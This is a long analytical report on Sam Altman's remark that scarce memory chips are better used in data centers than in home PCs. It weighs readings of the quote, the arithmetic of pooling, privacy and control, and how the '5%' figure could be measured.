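# Sam Altman's argument that scarce memory belongs in data centers rather than home PCs

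## What Altman said about home memory, and the terms needed to follow it

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued in October 2026 that scarce memory chips get more use in data centers than in home computers. He told the podcast host John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that it is "quite terrible" for people to have those chips sitting in machines that use them 5% of the time. He was responding to people who expect to run AI models on their own computers. Moore (2026) reported in *The people deserve to have their RAM too!* that the remark, made during a worldwide memory shortage, drew a bad reaction and that Elon Musk was among those who mocked it.

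Altman soon complained that the remark had been taken out of context. Whether he was right matters for the rest of this report, because an argument against buying memory to run AI at home differs from an argument against memory in home PCs, and evidence against one may not count against the other.

### Memory, models and utilization

The chips in dispute are dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), a computer's fast working memory. DRAM holds whatever the processor needs at the moment, such as open browser tabs, the scenery of a game or a half-written document. The "RAM" in a PC advertisement consists of DRAM chips, which are also found in phones, graphics cards and servers. DRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, while storage (a disk or solid-state drive) keeps its files.

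AI models need a lot of memory. A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, or weights, which its developer sets by training it on large amounts of text. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference. The processor has to read the parameters each time it produces a word or piece of a word, so they need to be in fast memory. A model with 30 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 30 gigabytes before the user has typed anything, which is nearly all the memory of a 32-gigabyte desktop.

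Most people get their inference from a data center. When they type a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers run the model and send back the answer. Local inference means running the model on one's own computer. It requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Altman, like many people, calls these models "open source", although strictly that term implies more than downloadable parameters.

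Utilization is the share of a resource's capacity that is in use over a stated period. For memory, it can be measured by the hours in which the memory is in use, the gigabytes that hold data, or the amount of data that moves in and out. These measures can differ widely. A PC left on overnight with forty browser tabs open may have most of its memory filled while hardly any data moves. Altman's figure, "5% of the time", appears to be a count of hours, and he gave no source for it. Five percent of the time is 72 minutes a day, or a little more than eight hours a week.

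### The shortage of 2026

A month before the interview, the technology commentator Michael Parekh called memory the next major point of friction in AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described a shortage that hits both data centers and the devices "in our hands and on our desks", and expected it to last a few years. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the supply. New supply takes years to arrive, so for now buyers are competing for limited output. AI chips and PCs compete for the same manufacturing capacity because the memory beside an AI chip is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked DRAM made on the same kind of production lines as PC memory.

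Computer buyers could plainly see the effects by October. Prices had risen steeply over the past year, and Micron had announced that it was leaving the consumer memory business, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says its “terrible”* (White, 2026), a report on the gaming site FRVR. This is the "supply-constrained environment" Altman had in mind, and his argument depends on it. If memory makers could produce as much DRAM as anyone wanted, a half-idle stick in a home PC would cost its owner a little money but wouldn't deprive anyone else of memory.

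### The exchange on Cheeky Pint

Altman spoke on Cheeky Pint, Collison's podcast of conversations over a drink, in the episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), released on 29 October. Most of the episode is not about home computers. It begins with security holes in PHP, a programming language common on the web, then covers mathematics and swarms of AI agents. The remark on home memory comes in a chapter headed "Compute", which opens at 25 minutes and 17 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM* puts the remark at about the 29-minute mark.

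Altman began with the people he disagreed with. "A lot of people want local inference," he said, according to White's transcription, and they somehow assume that "the problem is solved now". Their reasoning, as he understood it, is that open-source models will be available that people can run on their own computers, so "we're not going to need all the stuff" in the data center.

White's "[DRAM]" after "stuff" is an editorial addition that narrows what Altman said. "All the stuff" could just as well include the processors, the power supply and the buildings. On that reading, Altman was attacking the broader opinion that home machines running open-weight models will make much of the data-center boom unnecessary, and he chose to focus on memory in arguing against it.

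Altman then said, in the sentence that made the headlines, that "from a global allocation perspective" it is quite terrible for everybody to have "a bunch of the world's limited supply of DRAM" in their own computer "and being used 5% of the time". In economics, allocation means who gets how much of a limited supply. By calling it global, he was asking how to get the most use from the world's whole supply of memory, rather than what suits the person buying a PC.

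To cope with a market so short of supply, Altman said, "you want maximum utilization in the cloud", meaning in data centers that people reach over the internet. He added that somehow "many people's intuition is the opposite of that".

Altman's argument is that DRAM is limited for now, and the same chips can do more inference in a data center than at home. A chip in a home computer sits idle for most of the day, while one in a data center can serve another user as soon as the first stops. On this view, people who buy memory for local AI because they think it relieves the pressure on data centers are making the shortage worse, which seems to be what he meant by "the opposite of that".

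The published transcriptions differ slightly. Holwerda (2026), in *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM*, a short post on OSnews, reproduces the Tom's Hardware version, with "everybody", "being used" and "very supply-constrained environment". White has "everyone", "be used" and "very constrained environment", and keeps a false start at the end, where Altman says "everyone's" and corrects himself to "many people's". These differences don't alter the sense, but the correction shows Altman narrowing his claim from everyone to many people, while leaving the 5% figure uncorrected.

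White also reports that in the same interview Altman discussed Jalapeno, an AI processor that OpenAI is designing for itself, and said that in a world with limited silicon capacity "we all have a shared interest". White took this as a second case of Altman declaring that what his company wants is the right use of the world's chips. A more sympathetic reading is that Altman was repeating his earlier point that when chips are scarce, everyone gains from getting more work out of each one. Both readings are fair. Altman runs one of the world's largest buyers of computing capacity, so his argument that putting more memory in data centers serves the common good also serves OpenAI.

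### What Altman said afterwards

Altman first replied on 4 November in a post on X (formerly Twitter). The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus embedded the English text in *Sam Altman végre megszólalt, miután mindenkit kiborított a RAM-okkal kapcsolatos megjegyzésével*. Altman wrote that he would like memory to be plentiful everywhere, with home users free to install "as much as they want". He used an expletive to say how annoying it was to see the remark "taken out of context", and added that he had long argued that the world should "ramp up memory production".

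TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals*, published the next day, treated this as a retreat. It is hard to call it a retraction, because Altman did not dispute the wording of the quotation and said nothing about the 5% or utilization. He expressed a wish about how much memory there should be, while the October passage was about how to use memory when there is too little, and someone can hold both views without contradiction.

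Altman returned to the subject in a talk with the news organization Semafor, and two gaming publications reported his comments on 17 November. According to the headline of PC Gamer's report (Bentley, 2026, *Sam Altman says he reckons people should have RAM, actually*), he wants to "be clear" that he wants people to have a lot of RAM. GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy"* has the fullest quotations. Altman said that everybody should be able to buy plenty of memory for their own computer and that "home tinkering is great". He said people had "misinterpreted" his October remark, but that "there is a true part of it".

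Altman then restated the true part, which is that if the shortage continues, "the optimal thing" would be to share the memory and "have it working 100% of the time" rather than leave it "sometimes off in someone's edge device". An edge device is a user's machine, such as a laptop or phone, at the outer edge of the network. He added that there are "other tradeoffs", including people having their own inference at home, and that the best use of a limited supply "maybe is not the reason to make the decision".

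These remarks are a better guide to his position than the post on X because his argument has changed. In October he wanted to correct the mistake of running inference locally, but by November he counted local inference among the goods to weigh against efficiency. He also softened the contrast between home and data center by describing home computers as "sometimes off" rather than "used 5% of the time", a much weaker claim that is easier to defend. His claim about data centers became stronger, if he meant it literally, since he went from "maximum utilization" to memory that works 100% of the time.

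### The complaint about context

Most readers saw only the sentence containing "quite terrible," without the context on either side of it. In the lead-in, Altman says he is responding to people who think local inference will eliminate the need for data centers. In the sentence that follows, he says that all this applies if one is trying to deal with a shortage.

The two reports from 30 October include the lead-in, but none of the later quotations below do.

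| Report | Date in 2026 | Lead-in on local inference | "5% of the time" | "Maximum utilization in the cloud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30 October | quoted | quoted | quoted |
| Tom's Hardware | 30 October | paraphrased | quoted | quoted |
| Holwerda | 2 November | left out | quoted | quoted |
| PCWPlus | 5 November | left out | quoted in translation | left out |
| TechRadar | 5 November | left out | left out | quoted |
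| GamesRadar+ | 17 November | left out | quoted | paraphrased |

TechRadar's reporter introduced the quotation with the words "For full context", but gave a version that omitted the lead-in and had an ellipsis in place of the 5% figure. The article also said Altman objected to people "using RAM sticks in their computers", when he was objecting to nearly the opposite, memory that people own and do not use.

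The complaint is partly justified. A reader who saw only the one sentence could not have known that Altman was arguing with enthusiasts for home AI, and might reasonably have thought he was scolding anybody with a gaming PC. But the context helps him less than he suggested. He did not say in the October passage that people should have as much memory as they like; he added that on 4 November. The lead-in also does not change the wording of the sentence that follows, which is about "everybody" and their computers, with no exception for people who bought their memory to play games or edit video. The outlets that did have the lead-in were no kinder. White gave the fullest version of the passage and still concluded that Altman objects to ordinary people having any DRAM at all.

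### A narrow and a broad reading

People have read Altman's argument in two ways. On the narrow reading, he said that people should not buy extra memory to run AI at home while memory is scarce, because a data center would get more answers out of the same chips. On the broad reading, he said that home PCs in general should contain less memory so that data centers can have more. Suppose someone owns a desktop with 32 gigabytes for ordinary work and wants to add 64 more to run an open-weight model. The narrow claim applies only to the additional 64 gigabytes, while the broad claim applies to all 96 and to the memory in other people's home PCs.

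Most of the passage supports the narrow reading. Altman opened with "local inference" and open-source models on people's own computers, and he contrasted them with the cloud, which is the other place to run a model. He closed by saying that many people's intuition is the opposite of his. On the narrow reading, the obvious candidate for that intuition is that data centers would need less memory if everyone ran AI at home. It is harder to identify one on the broad reading, because few people have a view on how the world's DRAM should be split between homes and data centers.

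The broad reading rests on the middle sentence, which supports it well. "Everybody" is a broad term, "global allocation" refers to the whole supply, and "sitting in their own computer" describes any PC. The 5% figure also supports this reading, since it sounds like a guess about how people use ordinary computers. Somebody who has just spent a large sum on memory to run AI would presumably use it more than average. The press adopted the broad reading almost at once. On 30 October, Tom's Hardware said that Altman was calling local inference "and, by extension, people having DRAM in computers at home" quite terrible. The next day, Moon (2026), in *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM*, addressed computer owners in general.

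The narrow reading better captures what Altman was trying to say, but the reason he gave for it also supports a broader conclusion. If memory for home AI is a waste in a shortage because it sits idle for most of the day, then so is the memory in a gaming PC or office laptop that sits idle for most of the day. "By extension" is accurate because critics who read him broadly were taking his premise further than he had. He could block the extension by saying what makes AI memory different, for instance that a data center can do the same inference for the same person but can't as easily replace the memory that runs their web browser. He did not say that in October. In November he instead accepted the premise as the "true part" and denied that it should settle the decision.

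A third version of the argument, that Altman wants to take people's RAM, has no support in his words. He did not propose taking installed memory from anyone, in October or later. The claim appears in Holwerda's title, and Holwerda responded to it with a joke about installing an operating system too old to use most of the 64 gigabytes in the author's laptop. Allocation in a market concerns where chips go when their makers sell them. Altman came closest to going further in an aside to Semafor, "whether or not we'll decide to do it", about sharing memory so that it is always in use. He did not say who "we" are or how such a decision would be made, and he gave a reason against sharing in the same remark.

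## The case for sharing memory in data centers

Altman's case for putting memory in data centers applies the argument for shared washing machines to DRAM. Fifty households in an apartment building can manage with four or five machines because each household washes only a few times a week and they seldom all want the same hour. If every household bought its own, nearly all fifty machines would be idle at any given time. Altman made his case in two sentences and skipped several steps.

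### The argument in steps

With the missing steps filled in, it runs as follows.

1. The supply of DRAM is limited for now, so a chip that goes into a home computer is one that no data center gets. *Altman stated this.*
2. People who do a job on their own machines need enough memory there for the most demanding moments of the job. *He left this out.*
3. Those moments are rare. *He stated this, roughly, as "5% of the time".*
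4. Different people's demanding moments fall at different times. *He left this out.*
5. A data center can do the same job for the same person, using no more memory than the home machine would while the job runs. *He left this out.*
6. A shared stock of memory can therefore serve the same people with fewer chips. *He stated the result, as "maximum utilization in the cloud".*
7. While memory is short, it should go where it does the most work. *He implied this in October by calling the alternative "quite terrible", and in November he doubted that it should settle the decision.*

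*is the memory shortage intentional*, from the investor research arm Contrary Research, reported that DRAM stocks fell from nine and a half weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks by early December, and that prices had risen more than 600% by February 2026. On 4 November, Altman called for more production, which would remove his first premise, that memory is scarce. He did not withdraw his point about utilization, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *奥尔特曼回应内存言论争议* (2026).

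Altman's 5% figure describes how much of the time home memory is "used", but the argument depends on how much of the time its owner needs *all* of it. A PC might be on for eight hours a day and need its full 32 gigabytes for one of them. So 5% could be much too low an estimate of use but still about right for peak need.

In *Quite terrible* (2026), a report for the hardware site Notebookcheck, Sozinov objected that Altman had ignored the other reasons people need memory, including games, everyday applications and multitasking. A data center can replace a home PC for running a language model, and most people already use one that way. Companies also stream games and whole desktops from data centers, but there is some delay and the user still needs a computer at home.

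### A thousand people with 32 gigabytes each

The size of the saving depends on how many people want the memory at once. Suppose a thousand people each have a job that needs 32 gigabytes, the amount Tom's Hardware pictured in a reader's desktop, for 5% of the day, or 72 minutes. On their own machines, they need 1,000 × 32 = 32,000 gigabytes in total, however seldom they use it.

The 1,000 people could instead share memory in one place. If we assume for now that each person is equally likely to be active at any time of day, independently of the others, an average of 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 people are active at once. The actual number varies by chance, like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a weighted coin. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of such variation, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 7.

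An operator who plans for average demand plus three standard deviations needs 71 places of 32 gigabytes each. That is about 2,270 gigabytes, roughly one-fourteenth of what the separate machines hold. Demand would exceed 71 places for only about two minutes a day, during which someone would have to wait.

Larger pools save more memory per person, because the spare memory needed for chance peaks in use grows only with the square root of the number of people. Ten people sharing one machine would need three places, a saving of a little more than threefold. A million people would need about 50,650 places, a saving of nearly twentyfold. Twentyfold is the limit, since there must always be memory for the 5% who are active. A university or a mid-sized company with a thousand users already gets most of the possible saving, so this is an argument for sharing memory, but not particularly for sharing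 it through a company of OpenAI's size.

### When everyone wants it in the evening

People sleep, go to work and come home at similar hours, so their 72 minutes will not spread evenly over the day. Suppose they all fall in the six hours between 6 p.m. and midnight. On average, 200 of the thousand people are then active at any moment of the evening, with a standard deviation of about 13, and the operator needs 238 places, or about 7,600 gigabytes. The saving drops from 14-fold to about fourfold, although each person still uses the memory for 72 minutes.

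The same calculation gives the following results for other levels of demand, again with a thousand people and a margin of three standard deviations.

| Share of people active at the busiest time | Average number active then | Places needed | Memory needed (GB) | Saving compared with 32,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 640 | 50-fold |
| 5% | 50 | 71 | 2,272 | 14-fold |
| 10% | 100 | 129 | 4,128 | 7.8-fold |
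| 20% | 200 | 238 | 7,616 | 4.2-fold |
| 40% | 400 | 447 | 14,304 | 2.2-fold |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 | none |

The operator has to buy enough memory for the busiest time. If 20% of people are active then, the pool must have 238 places. This is true whether everyone needs the memory for 5% of the day, with use bunched in the evening, or for 20% of the day (nearly five hours), with use spread evenly around the clock.

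If people use the memory for more than 5% of the day and their peaks coincide, the effects multiply. People who need the memory for 20% of the day, all within the same six evening hours, are active 80% of the time during those hours. The pool then needs 838 places, which saves less than a fifth of the original memory. Altman's conclusion therefore holds if the 5% figure is somewhat too low or the peaks partly coincide, but not if both assumptions are far off.

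Besides daily routine, a popular new game or an outage at a rival service can send many people to the same machines within an hour. The calculation assumes that people use memory independently of one another, and a larger pool gives no protection against such a surge. An operator can either buy extra memory that sits idle on ordinary days or make people wait during the surge.

A shared pool still falls short of the ideal Altman described in November, when GamesRadar+ reported him speaking of memory "working 100% of the time". With demand spread evenly, the 71 places are occupied about 70% of the time. In the evening example, 238 places do the same total work but are occupied only 21% of the time over the whole day. That is four times the rate for memory at home, but most of the pool is still idle for most of the day. To raise that rate, the operator has to fill the quiet hours with other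 work, such as serving customers in other time zones or training new models. A worldwide AI company can do both, which would be harder with a smaller pool such as the university's, so OpenAI's size is an advantage here.

### What happens if people move their AI home

The arithmetic is a good argument against the expectation that home AI will relieve the data centers. Suppose the thousand people share a data center and decide to run their models at home instead. The data center can give up its 71 places, about 2,270 gigabytes, but the thousand people have to buy 32,000 gigabytes. The world's need for memory rises by nearly 30,000 gigabytes, or by more than 24,000 after allowing for the evening peak.

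Home memory is used least efficiently by people who use AI least. Someone who runs a model for 1% of the day, about a quarter of an hour, still needs enough memory to hold the whole model. A thousand such people need 50 times as much memory at home as they would in a shared pool. This figure excludes the further saving from batching, in which many users' requests share one copy of a model.

Altman's argument assumes that people buy new memory to run models at home. A gamer who already owns 32 gigabytes and runs a small model in it after playing adds nothing to the demand for chips. That gamer takes some work off the data center and uses memory that would otherwise be idle, which is an improvement by Altman's own standard.

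The saving is smaller for the broader claim that home PCs in general should hold less memory, because people who move their work to a data center still need a computer to reach it. If each of the thousand people keeps a PC with 8 gigabytes, the PCs hold 8,000 gigabytes and the pool holds about 2,270 more. The total is about a third of the original 32,000 gigabytes, compared with a fourteenth for the pool alone. With the evening peak included, the total is about half. The PCs' 8 gigabytes don't affect the narrower argument about extra memory for AI, because people would own an ordinary PC whether or not they ran models on it.

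### Time-sharing and the cloud

Computer scientists made much the same argument more than sixty years ago. Around 1960 a large computer cost millions of dollars, and a person working at it directly spent most of the time typing or thinking while the machine sat idle. John McCarthy, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. A group there under Fernando Corbató demonstrated such a system in 1961. The computer worked for each user in short turns, moving programs in and out of its small main memory between turns. Time-sharing let dozens of people use a machine that none of them could have afforded alone, and companies were soon selling it by the hour over telephone lines.

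Time-sharing systems also slowed down during the working day because demand from different users peaked at the same time. Some users began coming in at night for a faster response.

Time-sharing declined once chips became cheap, because its cost advantage had depended on expensive hardware. In the October interview on Cheeky Pint, Altman recalled meeting older engineers who would bring out a "gigantic Xerox Alto disk". The Alto, which Xerox built in 1973, was an early attempt to give one person a whole computer, and it sat idle whenever that person wasn't using it. By the 1980s, personal computers were cheap enough that millions of people could afford to leave one idle. That history supports Altman's argument while memory is scarce, but gives little reason to expect the argument to outlast the shortage.

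Sharing returned with cloud computing, in which companies such as Amazon rent out servers in their data centers by the hour. A business that owns its servers has to buy enough for its busiest hour, just as a PC owner does. *Above the Clouds* (2009), by Armbrust and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, cited estimates that data center servers ran at only 5% to 20% of capacity on average. The low end of that range matches Altman's figure for home memory, even though professionals ran these servers. Hardware in a data center stays busy only if it is shared by many users whose needs differ.

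Their example was a service that needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight, and 300 on average. If the business owns the servers, it pays for 500 around the clock, about 1.7 times what it uses. Renting can therefore be cheaper even when the cloud company charges more per hour than owning costs. If a rented hour costs three times as much, renting is still cheaper for anyone who needs the server less than a third of the time. For someone who needs it 5% of the time, renting is cheaper until a rented hour costs twenty times as much.

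But pooling frees hardly any memory when heavy users move their work to a data center. Someone who keeps a model busy day and night, for instance with AI agents that work while their owner sleeps, would always occupy a place in the pool. During a shortage, it would therefore be sensible for occasional users to share memory and constant users to own it, which is a narrower conclusion than Altman's remark about "everybody".

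Cloud companies waste memory too. According to the hardware news site TechPowerUp, they rent out servers in fixed combinations called instances, for example with two gigabytes of memory for each processor core. A customer who needs eight cores and only 6 gigabytes has to take 16, and nobody else can use the other 10 until the customer turns the instance off. Many instances leave part of their DRAM unused like this. If half the memory in the evening example went unused, the pool would need about 15,200 gigabytes, and the saving would fall from fourfold to twofold. When OpenAI serves ChatGPT, it runs the model itself and can assign memory as each request arrives. An AI company can therefore probably share memory among its own users more efficiently than a cloud company can among customers who rent servers.

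## The case for memory in people's own computers

Sam Altman gave good reasons for running AI at home more than a year before he criticized the idea. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The smaller one can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Altman wrote on X that people should be able to "directly control and modify their own AI when they need to", and that "the privacy benefits are obvious".

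The case against his October remark rests on much the same reasons. Someone can accept that a data center would get more answers out of the same chips by sharing them among users, and still think that a private or dependable answer is worth the extra memory.

### Privacy

A model on the user's own machine can answer a question without sending it anywhere. A question typed into ChatGPT goes to OpenAI, which normally keeps a record of the conversation. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have erased, including chats users had deleted. The order came in a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times, which alleges that OpenAI's models reproduce its articles. The software developer Simon Willison called the order "very worrying".

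OpenAI fought the order, and its duty to preserve new chats ended that September. But in January 2026 a district judge upheld another order, which required the company to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

The court order requiring OpenAI to keep users' chats is a strong example for the critics because OpenAI had not broken a promise. The court overrode the company's policy, so even a user who was right to trust OpenAI lost the power to delete a conversation. Most of the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A court can also demand the contents of a home computer, but the owner would know about it and could object.

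A defender of shared services can answer that privacy depends much more on what the operator stores than on where the memory is. The judge's order concerned saved logs, and a service that saves none can still share its DRAM among thousands of people. OpenAI already ran such a service for businesses whose contracts said it would retain nothing, and the order exempted them. Apple has gone further with Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from Apple devices on servers designed to keep no user data after they reply. Apple lets outside researchers inspect the software.

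Home computers are also vulnerable to theft and malware, and few owners can protect one as well as a security team protects a data center. So the privacy argument is strongest for people who handle sensitive material and can't get, or can't verify, a promise that the operator won't keep their data.

### Working without a connection

On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web, made ChatGPT, X and many other sites unreachable for many users for about three hours. An oversized file had crashed the software that routes requests. People who could not reach ChatGPT got no benefit from the memory in OpenAI's data centers, however efficiently it was being used. A model running on a laptop would have kept working, as it would on a plane or in a village with poor coverage.

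Three hours of outage is about 0.03% of a year, while a home computer that breaks down may be out of use for days. Someone who only wants a backup for outages can also run a small model in the memory they already have. Outages are therefore a poor reason to buy another 64 gigabytes, though people who regularly work offline, such as a ship's crew, have a better reason.

### Control over the model, its price and its terms

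When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many users preferred. After an outcry, Altman promised the next day that paying users could have GPT-4o back. In a statement that Willison reproduced, he admitted that the launch had been "a little more bumpy than we hoped for". OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Low use is a sensible reason for a company to drop a product, but the people still using GPT-4o in ChatGPT lost it. Users who download a model to their own computers can keep running it after the developer withdraws it.

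Companies also change how much use a subscription includes. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added weekly limits to its paid plans, partly because some subscribers were running its coding tool around the clock. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Sharing memory saves least for constant users like these, and at home their only limit would be the speed of their own machine.

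Open weights provide most of this control, whoever owns the memory. Many cloud companies run the same open-weight models, so a customer can switch if one raises its price or drops a model. A cautious user could also keep the model's file on a disk at home and rent memory only when running it. The loss of GPT-4o is therefore a better argument against closed models than against data centers.

Renting still carries some risks that owning removes. In a shortage, all the cloud companies may raise their prices together, and any of them can refuse a customer or forbid a use. But buyers of memory face high prices too. In *Sam Altman*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo, McKay (2026) doubted that 32 gigabytes of current PC memory would fall below $450 anytime soon. That sum would pay for nearly two years of a chatbot subscription at $20 a month, usually with a much stronger model than 32 gigabytes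 can hold. The memory should last longer than two years, however, and its owner can use it for other things.

Control also has a political side. Altman himself expressed concern in August 2026 that a small group could end up controlling AI, according to *Sam Altman voices fears* (Wheatley, 2026). If millions of people can run a capable model on their own machines, no single company or government can switch it off or alter it for all of them. This protects the models people already have, but people would still depend on a small number of developers for new ones.

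### One stock of memory for many tasks

A home computer shares its memory among its owner's tasks, much as a data center shares memory among people. Someone who edits video in the afternoon, plays a game in the evening and runs a model overnight may keep the same chips busy for most of the day. *If Sam Altman thinks gaming PCs only use RAM 5% of the time*, from the gaming site GamesRadar+, criticized the 5% figure for home use.

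Shared services can take over some of these tasks, but their providers decide how much people can use them. GeForce Now, run by the chipmaker Nvidia, streams games from data centers to people whose own computers could not run them. Nvidia capped new paying members at 100 hours a month in January 2025 and extended the cap to existing members a year later. Members can buy more hours, which people who run games on their own computers don't need to do.

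Nvidia's figures also give Altman some support. The company said 94% of members played for less than 100 hours a month, which is about 14% of the time. If players at home have similar habits, most gaming PCs spend at least 86% of the time not running games, although they may be doing other work.

The argument that PC memory has many uses is a good answer to the broad reading of Altman's remark, which covers ordinary PC memory. It is weaker against the narrow reading, which concerns memory that people buy specifically for AI. Few games can use an extra 64 gigabytes in a machine that already has 32. A video editor with large projects might fill all 96, but most gamers would use the added memory only when running an AI model.

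### The public reaction

Much of the reaction was mockery, though several of the jokes contain an argument. The number of hostile headlines is a poor guide to how many people objected independently, because Tom's Hardware, TechRadar, Windows Central, GamesRadar+ and PC Gamer all belong to the same publisher, Future.

A post on X, reproduced in Windows Central's *You don't hate him enough*, compared memory to a lawn mower used once a week and asked, "Should I rent one from OpenAI instead?" An hour of mowing a week is 0.6% of the time, far below Altman's 5%, yet people don't consider it scandalous to own a mower. People often buy things to have them on hand, even if they sit idle most of the time. But the comparison leaves out the shortage that Altman's argument depends on. If mowers were scarce, it would make sense for neighbors to share them, though they probably wouldn't need a company like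 OpenAI to arrange it.

The same post said "it wasn't consumers" who had caused the memory shortage. Another accused Altman of causing the shortage and then scolding people for hoarding. McKay likewise blamed high prices on data center construction. The cause of the shortage is relevant to who should cut back, and an appeal to "global allocation" leaves it out, though someone who helped cause a shortage can still be right about how to get the most out of what is left. The headline of Moore's report on Elon Musk's mockery also appeals to fairness, saying that the people "deserve to have their RAM too".

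GamesRadar+ reported that an engineer wrote a tool that emails Altman about the unused memory in a person's PC. The joke partly supports his point, since it works only if the PC has unused memory. But the tool measures only what is unused at one moment, and that memory may be full an hour later.

TechRadar's *'He can pry it from my cold, dead hands'* took its title from a slogan of American gun owners, and McKay ended with nearly the same words. The slogan does not answer Altman's argument, because he never proposed to seize anyone's memory.

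The more serious fear is that people could lose ownership without any seizure. If data centers outbid PC makers for chips, computers will cost more or come with less memory, and people who can no longer afford a capable machine will have to rent one. Jez Corden, who wrote the Windows Central article, accused Altman of wanting to deprive people of ownership, and recalled that Altman had earlier said he hoped to sell AI "on a meter", like water or electricity. McKay imagined a future in which people pay an OpenAI agent whenever they want to write a document or play a game.

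Renters have reason to worry about price increases. In October 2025 Microsoft raised the price of Game Pass Ultimate, a subscription to a library of games, from $19.99 to $29.99 a month. Subscribers had to pay the higher price or lose access to the library, while people who had bought their games could keep playing them at no extra charge.

Altman has said he wants people to own plenty of memory, and his earlier remarks on scarcity are consistent with that. At an event held by the investment company BlackRock, he said that if there is too little AI, it will go to the rich or be allocated by "central planning decisions". He thinks such decisions "almost always go badly", so it is best to "flood the market", the conservative outlet Blaze News reported.

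That is a fair answer to the claim that he wants people to own nothing, but it is in tension with his October argument. Judging home memory "from a global allocation perspective" means looking at the world's supply as a central planner would. If planners usually get such decisions wrong, there is a case for letting people decide what memory at home is worth to them.

### The charge of self-interest

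Andrew Freedman, who reported the remark for Tom's Hardware, wrote drily that Altman "has data centers full of memory" but seemed to think the problem was the RAM in a reader's desktop. McKay criticized Altman's proposal more directly, calling it "the distribution of resources optimal to him".

McKay conceded that central computing could be good in a society that gave everybody access to it, but objected to an arrangement that favors OpenAI. The objection is more than an accusation of bias, because people can share memory without OpenAI. A university or a cooperative could run open-weight models for its members.

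OpenAI earns most of its money by running models for other people. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals and businesses, and charges software developers according to how much text its models process and generate. In early 2026 it also began showing advertisements to some users on its free and cheapest paid plans.

This income has grown in step with OpenAI's data centers. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, reported that OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same period, annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Revenue was roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. If the ratio holds, a memory shortage that delays a new data center also delays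 revenue, and people who buy memory for their PCs are competing with OpenAI for supply.

Home AI could also take customers from OpenAI, though the direct loss might be small. If a million people gave up a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year, a little over 1% of the revenue Friar reported for 2025. Some of the people most likely to leave are heavy users, who cost the most to serve. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than expected. Losing developers who pay by the amount of text processed would be more serious.

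OpenAI has more at stake in what investors expect of future demand. It plans to spend $750 billion on infrastructure through 2030, according to McKay, and would struggle to raise the money if investors came to believe that home computers would make much of that infrastructure unnecessary.

OpenAI also wants people to keep coming to its own service. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, published in 2025 by the business newsletter Stratechery, Altman said that a site with a billion daily users would be worth more in five years than the most advanced model. Someone who runs a model at home doesn't need to visit the site.

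The gpt-oss models are evidence against the simplest version of the charge. A company determined to keep AI out of people's homes would be unlikely to give away a model that fits in 16 gigabytes of memory. But the release put little of OpenAI's income at risk, because its paid models were stronger and people could already download good open-weight models from Chinese companies. The release is evidence that OpenAI accepts home AI as a supplement to its service, but it doesn't show how the company would treat home AI as a serious rival.

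OpenAI's interest is a good reason to check what Altman said. He would probably have favored data centers whether or not they make better use of memory, so his support is weak evidence that they do. But having an interest doesn't make him wrong, and his critics have interests too. Musk has an AI company that competes with OpenAI and fills data centers with memory. Tom's Hardware, TechRadar and Windows Central may earn a commission when readers buy products through their links, and Tom's Hardware has a page of memory deals.

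Altman's motive matters more for the 5% figure than for the arithmetic of sharing, because anyone can redo the arithmetic but listeners had only his word for the figure.

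## Whether home memory is used 5% of the time

Altman did not say where the 5% came from or what he was counting. The word "used" has at least four possible meanings here, and an ordinary PC can come out near 5% on some of them and well above it on others:

1. the share of hours in which somebody is using the PC
2. the share of its memory that holds data, averaged over the day
3. the amount of data that moves in and out of memory, as a share of the most that could
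4. the share of hours in which the PC is running an AI model

### One PC measured in four ways

A PC with 32 gigabytes of memory might be switched on for four hours a day and run an AI model during one of them. While it is on, 60% of the memory might hold data.

By the first meaning, the PC's memory is used for four hours out of 24, or 17% of the time. The second is measured in gigabyte-hours, each of which is one gigabyte holding data for one hour. The PC could fill 32 × 24 = 768 gigabyte-hours a day and fills 19.2 × 4 = 76.8, or 10%. The hour of AI use is about 4% of the day.

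Two sticks of DDR5-5600, a common type in recent desktops, can move at most 89.6 gigabytes a second. Estimating how much of that the PC uses requires two more assumptions. The first is that it moves 10 gigabytes a second during its three ordinary hours. The second is that it moves 80 during the AI hour, because the processor has to read the model's parameters again for every word. The average over the day is then 4.6 gigabytes a second, or 5% of the maximum, and the AI hour accounts for nearly three-quarters of the data moved.

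The answers depend heavily on the owner's habits. The middle row below shows the PC just described, and the other two rows are based on the same assumptions about data transfer.

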